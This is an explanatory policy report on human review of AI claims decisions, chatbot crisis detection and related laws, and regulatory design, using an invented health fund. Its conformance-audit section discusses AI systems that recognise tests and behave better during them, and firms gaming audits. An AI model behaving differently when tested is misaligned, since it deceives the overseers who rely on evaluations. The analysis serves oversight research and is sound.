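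Green wants to shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the form of oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

One reply is that a reviewer can take account of a patient whose circumstances nobody foresaw, which approval in advance can't do. Another is that Allegheny's staff did catch errors, so review can work under good conditions. Neither reply satisfies Green's demand for evidence that review works in the particular setting. That demand is reasonable, and the fund could meet it fairly cheaply by testing its own reviewers. But his argument doesn't support keeping the assistant and dropping the reviewers, since patients would then get the same faulty drafts with no check.

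### What real review costs

The fund would need the most reviewers if all 10,000 of the assistant's monthly drafts were refusals. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours a month. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the fund would need 12.5 reviewers. Holidays, illness and training might reduce the useful hours to 130, and the fund would then need more than 15. If only 3,000 of the drafts were refusals, the work would take 600 hours, or about four people at 160 hours each.

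At one minute each, 10,000 reviews take 167 hours, or the work of roughly one employee. This saves more than eleven salaries, and both versions meet the wording of a rule that "a person reviews every refusal".

A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs about 17 minutes to read a fourteen-page letter with 300 words on each page, and would not finish the first page in one minute. Even the 12-minute average is enough only if most files are shorter. Some formal refusals, such as refusing a claim from someone who was never a member, need only a minute, and the fund can save time by separating these from medical refusals.

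### How to tell whether review is real

The override rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. A rate close to zero is a warning sign. From 2014, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The clerks probably had little time or reason to disagree, though the algorithm may have been excellent.

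A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in 2006 that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies they examined, often because so many alerts were irrelevant. If managers reward overrides, reviewers can also raise the rate by changing a few words of the system's output.

The rate is ambiguous because it mixes two things: how often the assistant errs and how often reviewers notice. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong and d the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a correct draft, then:

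override rate = e × d

An override rate of 2% could mean that 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch them all, or that 10% are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of them.

The fund can tell the two apart by planting errors. Suppose that over several months it slips 100 test claims into the normal queue, each with a refusal that its doctors know to be wrong. Reviewers catch 40, so d is about 40%. Suppose they also override 2% of the 10,000 real drafts each month, or 200, and a second doctor confirms that all 200 were wrong. The assistant is then making about 500 errors a month, and about 300 of them reach patients. With only 100 planted errors, d could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 50%, so reviewers could be missing between about 200 and 470 errors a month.

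The planted errors must resemble real ones. If they are all glaring, such as a refusal of insulin to a diabetic, the measured d will be too high. They must also be rare, because reviewers who see a planted error every ten minutes will be more alert than on an ordinary day. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

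Review times are the easiest figures to collect, and they are better for detecting bad review than for confirming good review. A doctor who approves a refusal based on a fourteen-page letter in 20 seconds hasn't read it. A 20-minute review doesn't prove that the doctor read the letter, because the file may have been open while the doctor did something else. The fund should look at the whole distribution, because an average of 12 minutes could hide hundreds of instant approvals among a few very long reviews. Times that shrink towards the end of a shift or the month suggest that reviewers are rushing to clear the queue.

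If most of the missed errors were in drafts approved instantly, the fund needs more reviewers or fewer drafts. If reviewers who take the full 12 minutes also miss most planted errors, hiring more reviewers won't help, and the fund should change what reviewers see or stop using the assistant to draft that kind of refusal.

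## When a conversation signals danger to someone

A doctor at the invented fund may take up to five working days to review an ordinary refusal, but someone may have to act within minutes if a patient tells the assistant at eleven at night that after tomorrow they won't need the operation. That conversation contains no draft decision, so the fund's rules for reviewing refusals would not apply to it.

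### How software detects danger

The usual detector is a classifier, a model that reads a message and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each type of danger, such as self-harm, abuse or planned violence. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. A list of alarming words is cheaper but works badly, because it would flag "This waiting list is killing me" and miss the patient's remark about tomorrow.

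Some messages are alarming only in context. "He gets home at six" seems harmless unless the user mentioned twenty messages earlier that her husband beats her. An operator can run a slower model over the whole conversation to catch such messages. Context can also make a message less alarming, for example if the user is writing a novel or asking on behalf of a friend. Planned violence is probably the hardest danger to detect, since a person who intends an attack has good reason to hide it.

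Detecting signs of danger in a conversation is useful only if it leads to a response. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

### From a changed answer to a police visit

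| Response | Who learns of the danger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drops the original topic and asks about the person's safety | Nobody else | Nobody can come to help |
| It shows a helpline number | The helpline, if the person calls | Many people won't call |
| A human reviewer reads the conversation | The operator's staff | The person loses privacy, and the review takes time |
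| The operator contacts someone the user has named | A friend or relative | That person may be the source of the danger |
| The operator calls an ambulance | The emergency services | The operator may not know where the user is |
| The operator tells the police | The police | A police visit can frighten or endanger the person |

Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no sign that asking people about suicide gives them the idea, so the first response is less risky than it may seem. The later responses depend on what the operator knows. The fund has every patient's address, but a general chatbot may have only an email address. In cases of abuse, calling the family could make things worse, and a victim may want advice about leaving long before she wants anyone to intervene.

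### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

Chatbots have mostly handled explicit statements better than ambiguous ones. In a 2025 study led by the research organisation RAND, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group. In the next-highest group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

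Specialised products did no better in another test. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbot apps a series of messages from a simulated user whose suicidal thoughts grew more serious. None of the apps met the researchers' standard for an adequate response, and almost half did not meet even the standard for a marginal one.

In a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, Ramaswamy and colleagues found a more worrying fault. The service's crisis message sometimes appeared for users who mentioned no method of suicide and sometimes failed to appear for users who described one, although a specific plan normally signals greater danger.

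Developers have since replaced most of these models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But these are the company's own tests, and the clinicians who graded its models' answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, a weakness that tests with single questions miss.

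### California and New York

Both states regulate companion chatbots, systems that can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

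From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe the operator's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, without any personal information. That number will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose chatbot shows the helpline after every sad message will report more referrals than one whose chatbot misses half the people in danger, and neither figure shows whether anyone got help. The law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

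A second Californian law, SB 1119, adds duties towards children. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, or both. It should not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any notice it sends. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, but describes a stricter duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

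If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The same retention requirement applies after it sends a parent a warning. These duties start in July 2027.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* analysis (2026) describes an earlier, broader version of the bill, which required notifying a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of harm, including financial harm and invasion of privacy. Industry groups called the bill overly prescriptive, while several children's organisations wanted it stronger.

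New York's law, in force since November 2025, is much shorter. An AI companion must contain a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* page (2025). Operators don't have to publish the protocol or report how often they use it. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. But AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) shows the definition covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. A chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions might therefore not be covered, even if it does the other two.

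### The human takeover that China dropped

China came close to requiring a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) included this requirement in draft rules on humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. In such cases, the provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A separate article required providers to report users with serious safety problems to the authorities.

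The final measures, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, do not include the takeover or the report about individual users (full text in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). Article 13 requires a provider that notices extreme emotions in a user to respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance. It must also promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at sign-up. Article 13 makes no exception for a guardian who is abusing the user, although the provider could perhaps call the emergency contact instead.

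Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authority before launch, after major changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how they identify and handle extreme situations. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

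| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 (children) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required response | Crisis referral | Crisis referral; for imminent danger, notice to a linked parent or direct helpline access | Crisis referral | Calming content; for danger to life, intervention and a call to the guardian or emergency contact |
| Written down or kept | Protocol | Protocol, risk assessment, some conversations for three years | Protocol | Emergency procedures, logs, records of action on serious service risks |
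| Published | Details of the protocol | Child safety policy; summary of audits | Nothing | No crisis protocol |
| Reported to the state | Yearly referral count and protocols, from July 2027 | Summary of audits, with the first due by 2029 for large operators | Nothing | Safety assessment |

None of these rules requires an operator to call the police, or to warn anyone about a user who plans to hurt someone else. They all exclude ordinary customer service systems, although a patient in despair may write to whichever chatbot is open. The rules therefore wouldn't cover the invented fund's assistant even if it operated in these places.

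### What false alarms would cost the invented fund

Suppose 200 of the fund's 200,000 monthly conversations need immediate attention from a person. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The right-hand column shows the same detector with a higher threshold.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger it catches | 95% | 80% |
| Other conversations it flags | 2% | 0.2% |
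| True alarms a month | 190 | 160 |
| False alarms a month | 3,996 | 400 |
| People missed | 10 | 40 |
| Alarms that are true | 4.5% | 29% |
| Review time at ten minutes an alarm | 698 hours | 93 hours |

At the sensitive setting, the detector classifies 98% of conversations correctly, but more than 95% of its alarms are false because people who don't need help outnumber those who do by almost a thousand to one. A better detector would reduce the problem, but even an error rate of 0.1% would produce about as many false alarms as true ones.

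The 698 hours of review equal the working time of four or five employees, but more are needed because alarms also come at night. A month has about 730 hours, so one reviewer always on duty would be busy 96% of the time. Because alarms arrive irregularly, the average wait at that workload would be nearly two hours. Two reviewers always on duty would cut the wait to less than two minutes, but the fund would need about nine full-time employees.

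The strict setting takes about 600 fewer hours of review a month than the sensitive one but misses 30 more people, so finding each of those people takes about 20 hours. Most health insurers would consider that worth paying for. But if every alarm sent a police car, the sensitive setting would cause almost 4,000 needless visits a month.

Human review reduces those visits. If reviewers recognise 95% of the true alarms and misjudge 2% of the false ones, they will pass on about 180 people in danger and 80 others. The share of true alarms rises from 4.5% to 69%, but about ten more people in danger are missed. Reviewers who see twenty false alarms for every true one may well be less accurate than this.

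For the largest chatbots, even a perfect detector would create an enormous workload. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would require about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Staffing may be one reason China dropped the takeover requirement.

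### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company said it found the account through automated tools and human investigations that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News, she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders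 decided that the messages did not show an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but found that it did not meet the company's threshold for referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

The software flagged the case and people discussed it, but it went no further because it didn't meet the threshold. Imminence is a reasonable test for sending an ambulance, but it works badly for planned violence, because an attack eight months away isn't imminent when the first signs appear. Banning the account may have made matters worse, since a company loses sight of a user it bans and the ban alerts nobody else.

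The police had information that OpenAI probably lacked. Israel National News reports that officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A referral from OpenAI would have let the police combine that history with what the company knew. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack. Many users who write about shootings never hurt anyone.

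On 26 February, OpenAI said that under policy changes it had already made, it would have sent the messages to the police. It also promised further steps to meet the federal government's concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

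In a statement by Eby, the Government of British Columbia (2026) confirmed that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI and social media companies. After the apology, CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, pointed out that no clear legal framework yet required AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. Companies therefore decide for themselves when to do so, without public accountability, and a company that voluntarily lowers its threshold for alerting them can raise it again.

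### Where to set the threshold

The case for a low threshold is that failing to escalate can end in a death, while an unnecessary phone call usually does no lasting harm. A police visit is riskier. In the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed had signs of mental illness. The American Civil Liberties Union has long argued that health workers, rather than armed officers, should respond to mental health emergencies.

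Crisis counsellors generally try the least intrusive response first. The American 988 helpline involves emergency services in fewer than 2% of calls, and Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by transgender people, doesn't call them without the caller's consent. Chatbot operators have less information than a counsellor, who can ask questions and hear the caller's voice. Clinicians have asked for proof that automated detection helps. After Facebook began scanning posts for suicide risk, Barnett and Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that the company should be as open about its methods and results as medical researchers are.

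The strongest objection to a low threshold is that people may stop confiding. In a 1997 experiment, Ford and colleagues found that an assurance of confidentiality raised the share of teenagers willing to tell a doctor about sensitive matters, including mental health, from 39% to 46.5%. Laws in many American states require therapists to warn potential victims when a patient threatens violence. Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that these laws increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided them. This estimate is much less secure than the experimental result because differences between states are hard to rule out as an explanation.

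By the fund's figures, if the sensitive setting made 16% of the 200 people in danger keep quiet, the detector would find only 160 of them, no more than the strict setting. In Ford's experiment, teenagers given no assurance were about 16% less likely to be willing to disclose. Adults writing to an insurer may behave quite differently, and no comparable measurement seems to exist for chatbots.

Most of the dispute is about what happens after an alarm, so the fund can use a separate threshold for each response. At a low score, the assistant would ask about the patient's safety and show a helpline. At a higher score, it would send the conversation to a nurse, who would phone the patient. The nurse would call an ambulance only if the danger seemed immediate and the patient refused help or couldn't be reached, and would involve the police mainly when someone else was at risk. For threats against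 others, the nurse should consider how specific and persistent the threats are and how soon the person might act.

The fund also needs a legal basis for this. The GDPR allows an organisation to use health data to save a life when the person can't consent. That fits an unconscious patient better than a distressed one, so the fund should look for a basis in national law too. Before patients start typing, the fund should tell them that a nurse may read messages that suggest danger, and when it might contact someone else. Some patients will then write less openly, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they first learned of the practice when an ambulance arrived.

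## How regulators decide what to require

The invented fund can set its own thresholds for alerting a nurse because no law sets them. A government that wanted to set one by law would have to choose where to write the rule, how specific to make it and which organisations to cover. It would face the same choices for logging, testing and incident reporting, and a poor choice can make a sensible duty ineffective.

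### Where to write the rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives little detail on the scope of its duties (Eichen, *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). The science ministry filled many gaps with a binding decree and non-binding guidelines. A ministry can write a decree much faster than a legislature can pass a statute, but the public may have less influence on it. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported a 40-day comment period ending on 22 December 2025. Two days after the period ended, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

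Guidance is even easier to publish, but it has no legal force of its own. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* describes reporting near misses as good practice, and an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

Licence conditions can take effect quickly. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. About three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Public buyers can similarly impose duties through contracts, as the invented fund does when it requires its vendor to announce model changes.

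| Instrument | Example | Legal force | Speed | Public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | AI Act | Binding | Over three years from proposal to entry into force | Debate among elected legislators |
| Delegated rule | South Korea's decree | Binding within the limits of the statute | About four and a half months from first draft to entry into force | Formal comment period |
| Technical standard | Draft European logging standard | Voluntary; presumption of compliance once cited | Four years from the Commission's request to planned publication | Expert committees and a consultation |
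| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance | About ten months | Nearly 1,000 participants |
| Guidance | Australia's AI guidance | None by itself | Can take weeks | Up to the publisher |
| Licence or purchase condition | Driverless-car permits | Binding on the holder or supplier | Can take days | Often little |

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing who writes a requirement by asking who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether anyone can oversee the writer. For the fund, a legislature might decide that a doctor must review medical refusals, because that is a political choice about patients' rights. A standards body could define the format of the log.

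### One logging duty in three styles

A regulator can intervene when an organisation plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call the rules for these stages management-based, technology-based and performance-based, respectively. The table gives an invented example of each type of rule for logging by health insurers.

| Style | Rule | What an inspector checks | How an insurer could comply and still fail patients |
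|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the action | Record eight listed fields for every draft decision | Whether the fields are there | The list has no field for pages that never reached the model |
| Prescribe the result | For any refusal in the past five years, produce within two days the evidence the system read, its draft and the approval | Fifty refusals chosen at random | It can reconstruct every wrongful refusal perfectly, but never looks for them |
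| Require a plan | Identify how the system could harm patients, justify which events to log, follow the plan and review it yearly | The plan, and whether the insurer follows it | Nobody thought of long letters |

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, prescribing results works when the regulator can measure them cheaply, and prescribing actions works when firms have similar operations and stable technology. Where neither condition holds, there is a strong case for requiring firms to plan.

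American meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, which rarely reveal bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant must find the points in its own process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor those points and record any corrections. Plants don't need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors can later find the plans inadequate.

AI systems usually meet neither condition. A claims assistant has little in common with a gas-network controller, both may change several times a year, and wrongful refusals are hard to count. This helps explain why Article 12 and the draft logging standards leave providers to choose most of the events to log through a risk analysis. Remote biometric identification systems are the exception, probably because they all do much the same job.

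The quality of a log is much easier to measure than harm to patients. An inspector can pick fifty decisions and check whether the fund can reconstruct them. A rule about results would therefore suit logging better than it suits most other duties, and would not depend on the vendor having thought of the right hazard.

Planning rules also differ in whether firms must carry out their plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but not to follow the plan. US workplace safety rules on dangerous chemicals are stricter, requiring firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. If a logging rule copied the Massachusetts model, a vendor could comply by writing an excellent plan, even if it recorded almost nothing.

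### How specific to be

Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", to specific rules, such as a limit of 70 miles per hour. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking or evasion. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Principles last longer, but firms are less sure what they require, and regulators have to judge each case.

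How specific a rule should be can depend on the duty. Regulators can set an exact reporting deadline, such as 15 days, because everyone can recognise a late report. But an exact pass mark for challenge tests would be premature in most sectors, since nobody knows which score shows that a system is safe.

For developers of the most capable models, Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start mostly with principles, supervise closely and add rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that developers know more than regulators about safety practices and can cope with legal uncertainty. A rural clinic may have neither advantage and might prefer an exact list of requirements.

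The advice also depends on regulators that can judge a firm's choices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A regulator whose staff can't assess a risk analysis may achieve more with a crude rule if it can check compliance.

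### Which organisations to cover

Legislators usually put heavier duties on some organisations than on others. Each way of drawing the line has its own weakness:

| Line | Example | How to avoid it | Where it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | AI Act's high-risk list | Describe a system that proposes decisions as a summarising tool | Misses harmful uses that nobody listed |
| People affected | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Split one service into several | Misses a system that ranks 300 patients for transplants |
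| Capability, measured by training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or spend more computing power when answering | Misses efficient models and catches some harmless large ones |
| Company size | Extra duties in California's SB 53 above $500 million in revenue | License the model to a small firm | Misses a small company whose software many hospitals use |

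Schuett and colleagues describe compute as only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, so they treat a compute threshold as a first filter before a proper risk assessment. Company size is an even weaker guide to harm than compute, but it better indicates which companies can afford the work. It therefore makes more sense to simplify a duty for smaller companies than to exempt them from it.

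### South Korea's lines and the EU's

South Korea uses both a list of areas and a compute threshold:

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the strictest duties on uses | Listed use, even if a person takes the final decision | Listed area plus potential for significant impact; genuine human review usually takes a system out |
| Who has the duties | Mainly the provider | Developer and the business serving users, according to what each controls |
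| Line for the largest models | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and potential for widespread impact |
| Incident reports for those models | Without undue delay | Within 24 hours, then follow-ups within 7 and 15 days |
| Start | December 2027 for listed uses | January 2026 |

If the invented fund were Korean, its assistant would probably be in a listed area. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes public institutions' decisions that affect the public, such as verifying eligibility. The fund would then assess whether the assistant could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. According to Eichen, the ministry's guidelines generally treat a system as outside the category if a person with proper authority substantively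 reviews its output and makes the final decision. The system is more likely to be inside the category if that person approves the output with little real review.

This gives the fund a reason to take review seriously. But the fund does the assessment itself before the assistant goes into use, and confirmation from the ministry is optional. Handlers who read every letter in January may sign drafts unread during a backlog in June. The assistant could then become high-impact with no change to its software, and an assessment from January would not show it. The EU's dividing line is harder to avoid by adding a reviewer, because that doesn't change what the system is for.

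In January 2026 the Korean government said no domestic service was yet high-impact and no existing model met the criteria for the largest models, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Compute alone can't explain the statement about models, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The government is also generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where there is serious social harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

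Critics disagree about whether the Korean law covers too much or too little. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects that the law's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that it relies on reporting about processes rather than on performance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* describes complaints that the high-impact category is too narrow and leaves out surveillance. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can define AI broadly and still exempt some of its most harmful uses. The boundaries were still unclear to businesses by November 2026. Kim (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reports criticism that the Act doesn't make clear who has which duties or how to settle responsibility when an AI system itself takes a harmful action.

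### Conformance as an error budget

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes a rule about results and develops it in mathematical detail. A deployer would file a claim about one exact configuration of its system, such as "fails in less than 5% of cases". The claim would also state the expected mix of cases, a level of statistical confidence and an expiry date. Any change to the configuration would end the claim.

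A bad system can always pass an audit by luck and receive a wrongful certificate. The "error budget" is the total risk of this that the regulator would allow each firm, and the firm would divide it among its systems. The budget does not limit wrongful decisions. If the failure limit is 5%, the allowed risk of a wrongful certificate is 2.5% and the sample is 400 cases, a system passes if it fails at most 11 of them. A system right at the 5% limit would fail about 20 on average.

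| Who | Role in the scheme |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Fixes the firm's total risk of wrongful certificates, and the groups of people who need a separate guarantee |
| Deployer | Declares the exact configuration and the mix of cases, and discloses what its fallback costs |
| Independent adjudicator | Draws the sample and judges the outcomes |
| Cloud or other platform | Compares the declared mix with real traffic, and can block undeclared configurations |

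The deployer has a clear motive to misstate its mix of cases. Suppose the invented fund's assistant errs in 2% of ordinary claims and 35% of claims with long letters, and a tenth of all claims have long letters. Its overall error rate is 5.3%, so it should fail, and an audit that sampled the true mix would pass it only about 1% of the time. If the fund declares that just 2% of claims have long letters and the auditor samples accordingly, the chance of passing rises to about 62%.

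deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and real traffic. In simulations, systems that should have failed had a 46% chance of a certificate without the penalty and 0.2% with a heavy one. No finite penalty guarantees complete honesty, because a small misstatement can gain the firm more than it costs.

The scheme also deals with systems that recognise tests and behave better during them. Before the period starts, the adjudicator randomly selects which real cases to check and publishes a locked fingerprint of the selection, so that it can't change the selection later. It judges those cases afterwards. In one simulation, a system with a 6% failure rate that recognised every ordinary test passed 74% of the time under ordinary testing, but only 0.2% of the time with the sealed selection. Sampling real cases would also remove much of the reward for declaring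 a false mix of cases, since the sample follows real traffic.

Other ways to game the scheme are harder to block:

- **Repeated attempts.** A firm that withdraws a system and re-enters with a fresh budget each time will eventually get lucky. Halving the budget at each attempt prevents this, but in simulations it also denied certificates to about four in five acceptable versions.
- **New companies.** A firm could move systems into subsidiaries to obtain more budgets, unless the regulator tracks ownership.
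- **Small groups.** If 1% of cases fail at three times the limit while the rest do well, an ordinary audit would probably miss it. A separate guarantee for that group would take 31,200 audited cases.
- **A friendly adjudicator.** If the deployer controls who judges the outcomes, the statistics are worthless.

deVadoss also points out that a regulator who counts only the AI system's failures will always favour switching it off. At the fund, that could mean a backlog that harms more patients than the assistant did.

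The proposal best suits large numbers of decisions on which experts agree. It is harder to apply to value-sensitive uses, where two honest adjudicators might disagree about whether a refusal was a failure. Its model also treats all failures as equally serious, so a misprinted membership card would count as much as a wrongful refusal of surgery. deVadoss describes severity weights as a simple extension, but choosing them would be politically difficult. Nobody has tried the proposal on a real system.

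### How a European standard acquires legal effect

Bisconti and Galisai describe the route to a harmonised standard:

1. The European Commission requests a standard, naming the legal provisions it should support and a target date.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC prepares the text with experts from national delegations.
3. An annex matches the clauses to the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
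4. National standards bodies comment on the draft and, unless the committee skips this stage, vote on it.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of compliance.

The presumption mainly changes what a provider has to prove. The fund's vendor could point to the standard instead of defending its own logging method in detail, though an authority could still show that the system broke the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that vaguely matching the standard's clauses to the law's provisions would weaken the presumption and invite litigation.

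The main criticism is that private committees make political choices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argues that standards bodies lack experience with fundamental rights and that consumer groups have little practical influence in them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Standards bodies also normally charge for their documents, which limits public access. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

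Supporters of letting companies help write the standards argue that companies have most of the engineering knowledge and that the Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. This argument is convincing for the format of a log entry, but much less so for how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Elected legislators or a health regulator should decide that openly.

### Sector regulators or a general one

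A health insurance supervisor knows what a wrongful refusal can do to a patient and already receives complaints about insurers. A general AI regulator would need years to learn as much about every sector. Bisconti and Galisai's argument for sector standards also supports using sector regulators, because how much error is acceptable depends on the work the system does.

Relying on sector regulators alone leaves gaps. In 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators apply common AI principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that recruitment and other parts of the economy had no dedicated regulator or only partial regulation. A fault in a language model may affect a bank, a school and a hospital in the same week, and three regulators might each see only a minor problem.

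The EU combines the two approaches. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors normally oversee banks' high-risk systems, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. For the invented fund, the health insurance supervisor could sensibly set the acceptable error rate for refusals, and a general authority could investigate faults in the underlying model. This division would work only if each had to pass relevant incident reports to the other.

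### Licensed private verifiers

Private firms could supply some of the expertise that public authorities lack. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed firm of their choice. The private regulators would compete on cost and method, and governments could withdraw the licence of any that missed the required outcomes. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further by giving developers certified by a private body a defence in some injury lawsuits.

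Companies may choose the most lenient verifier. Private certification has also failed in medicine. The German company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it.

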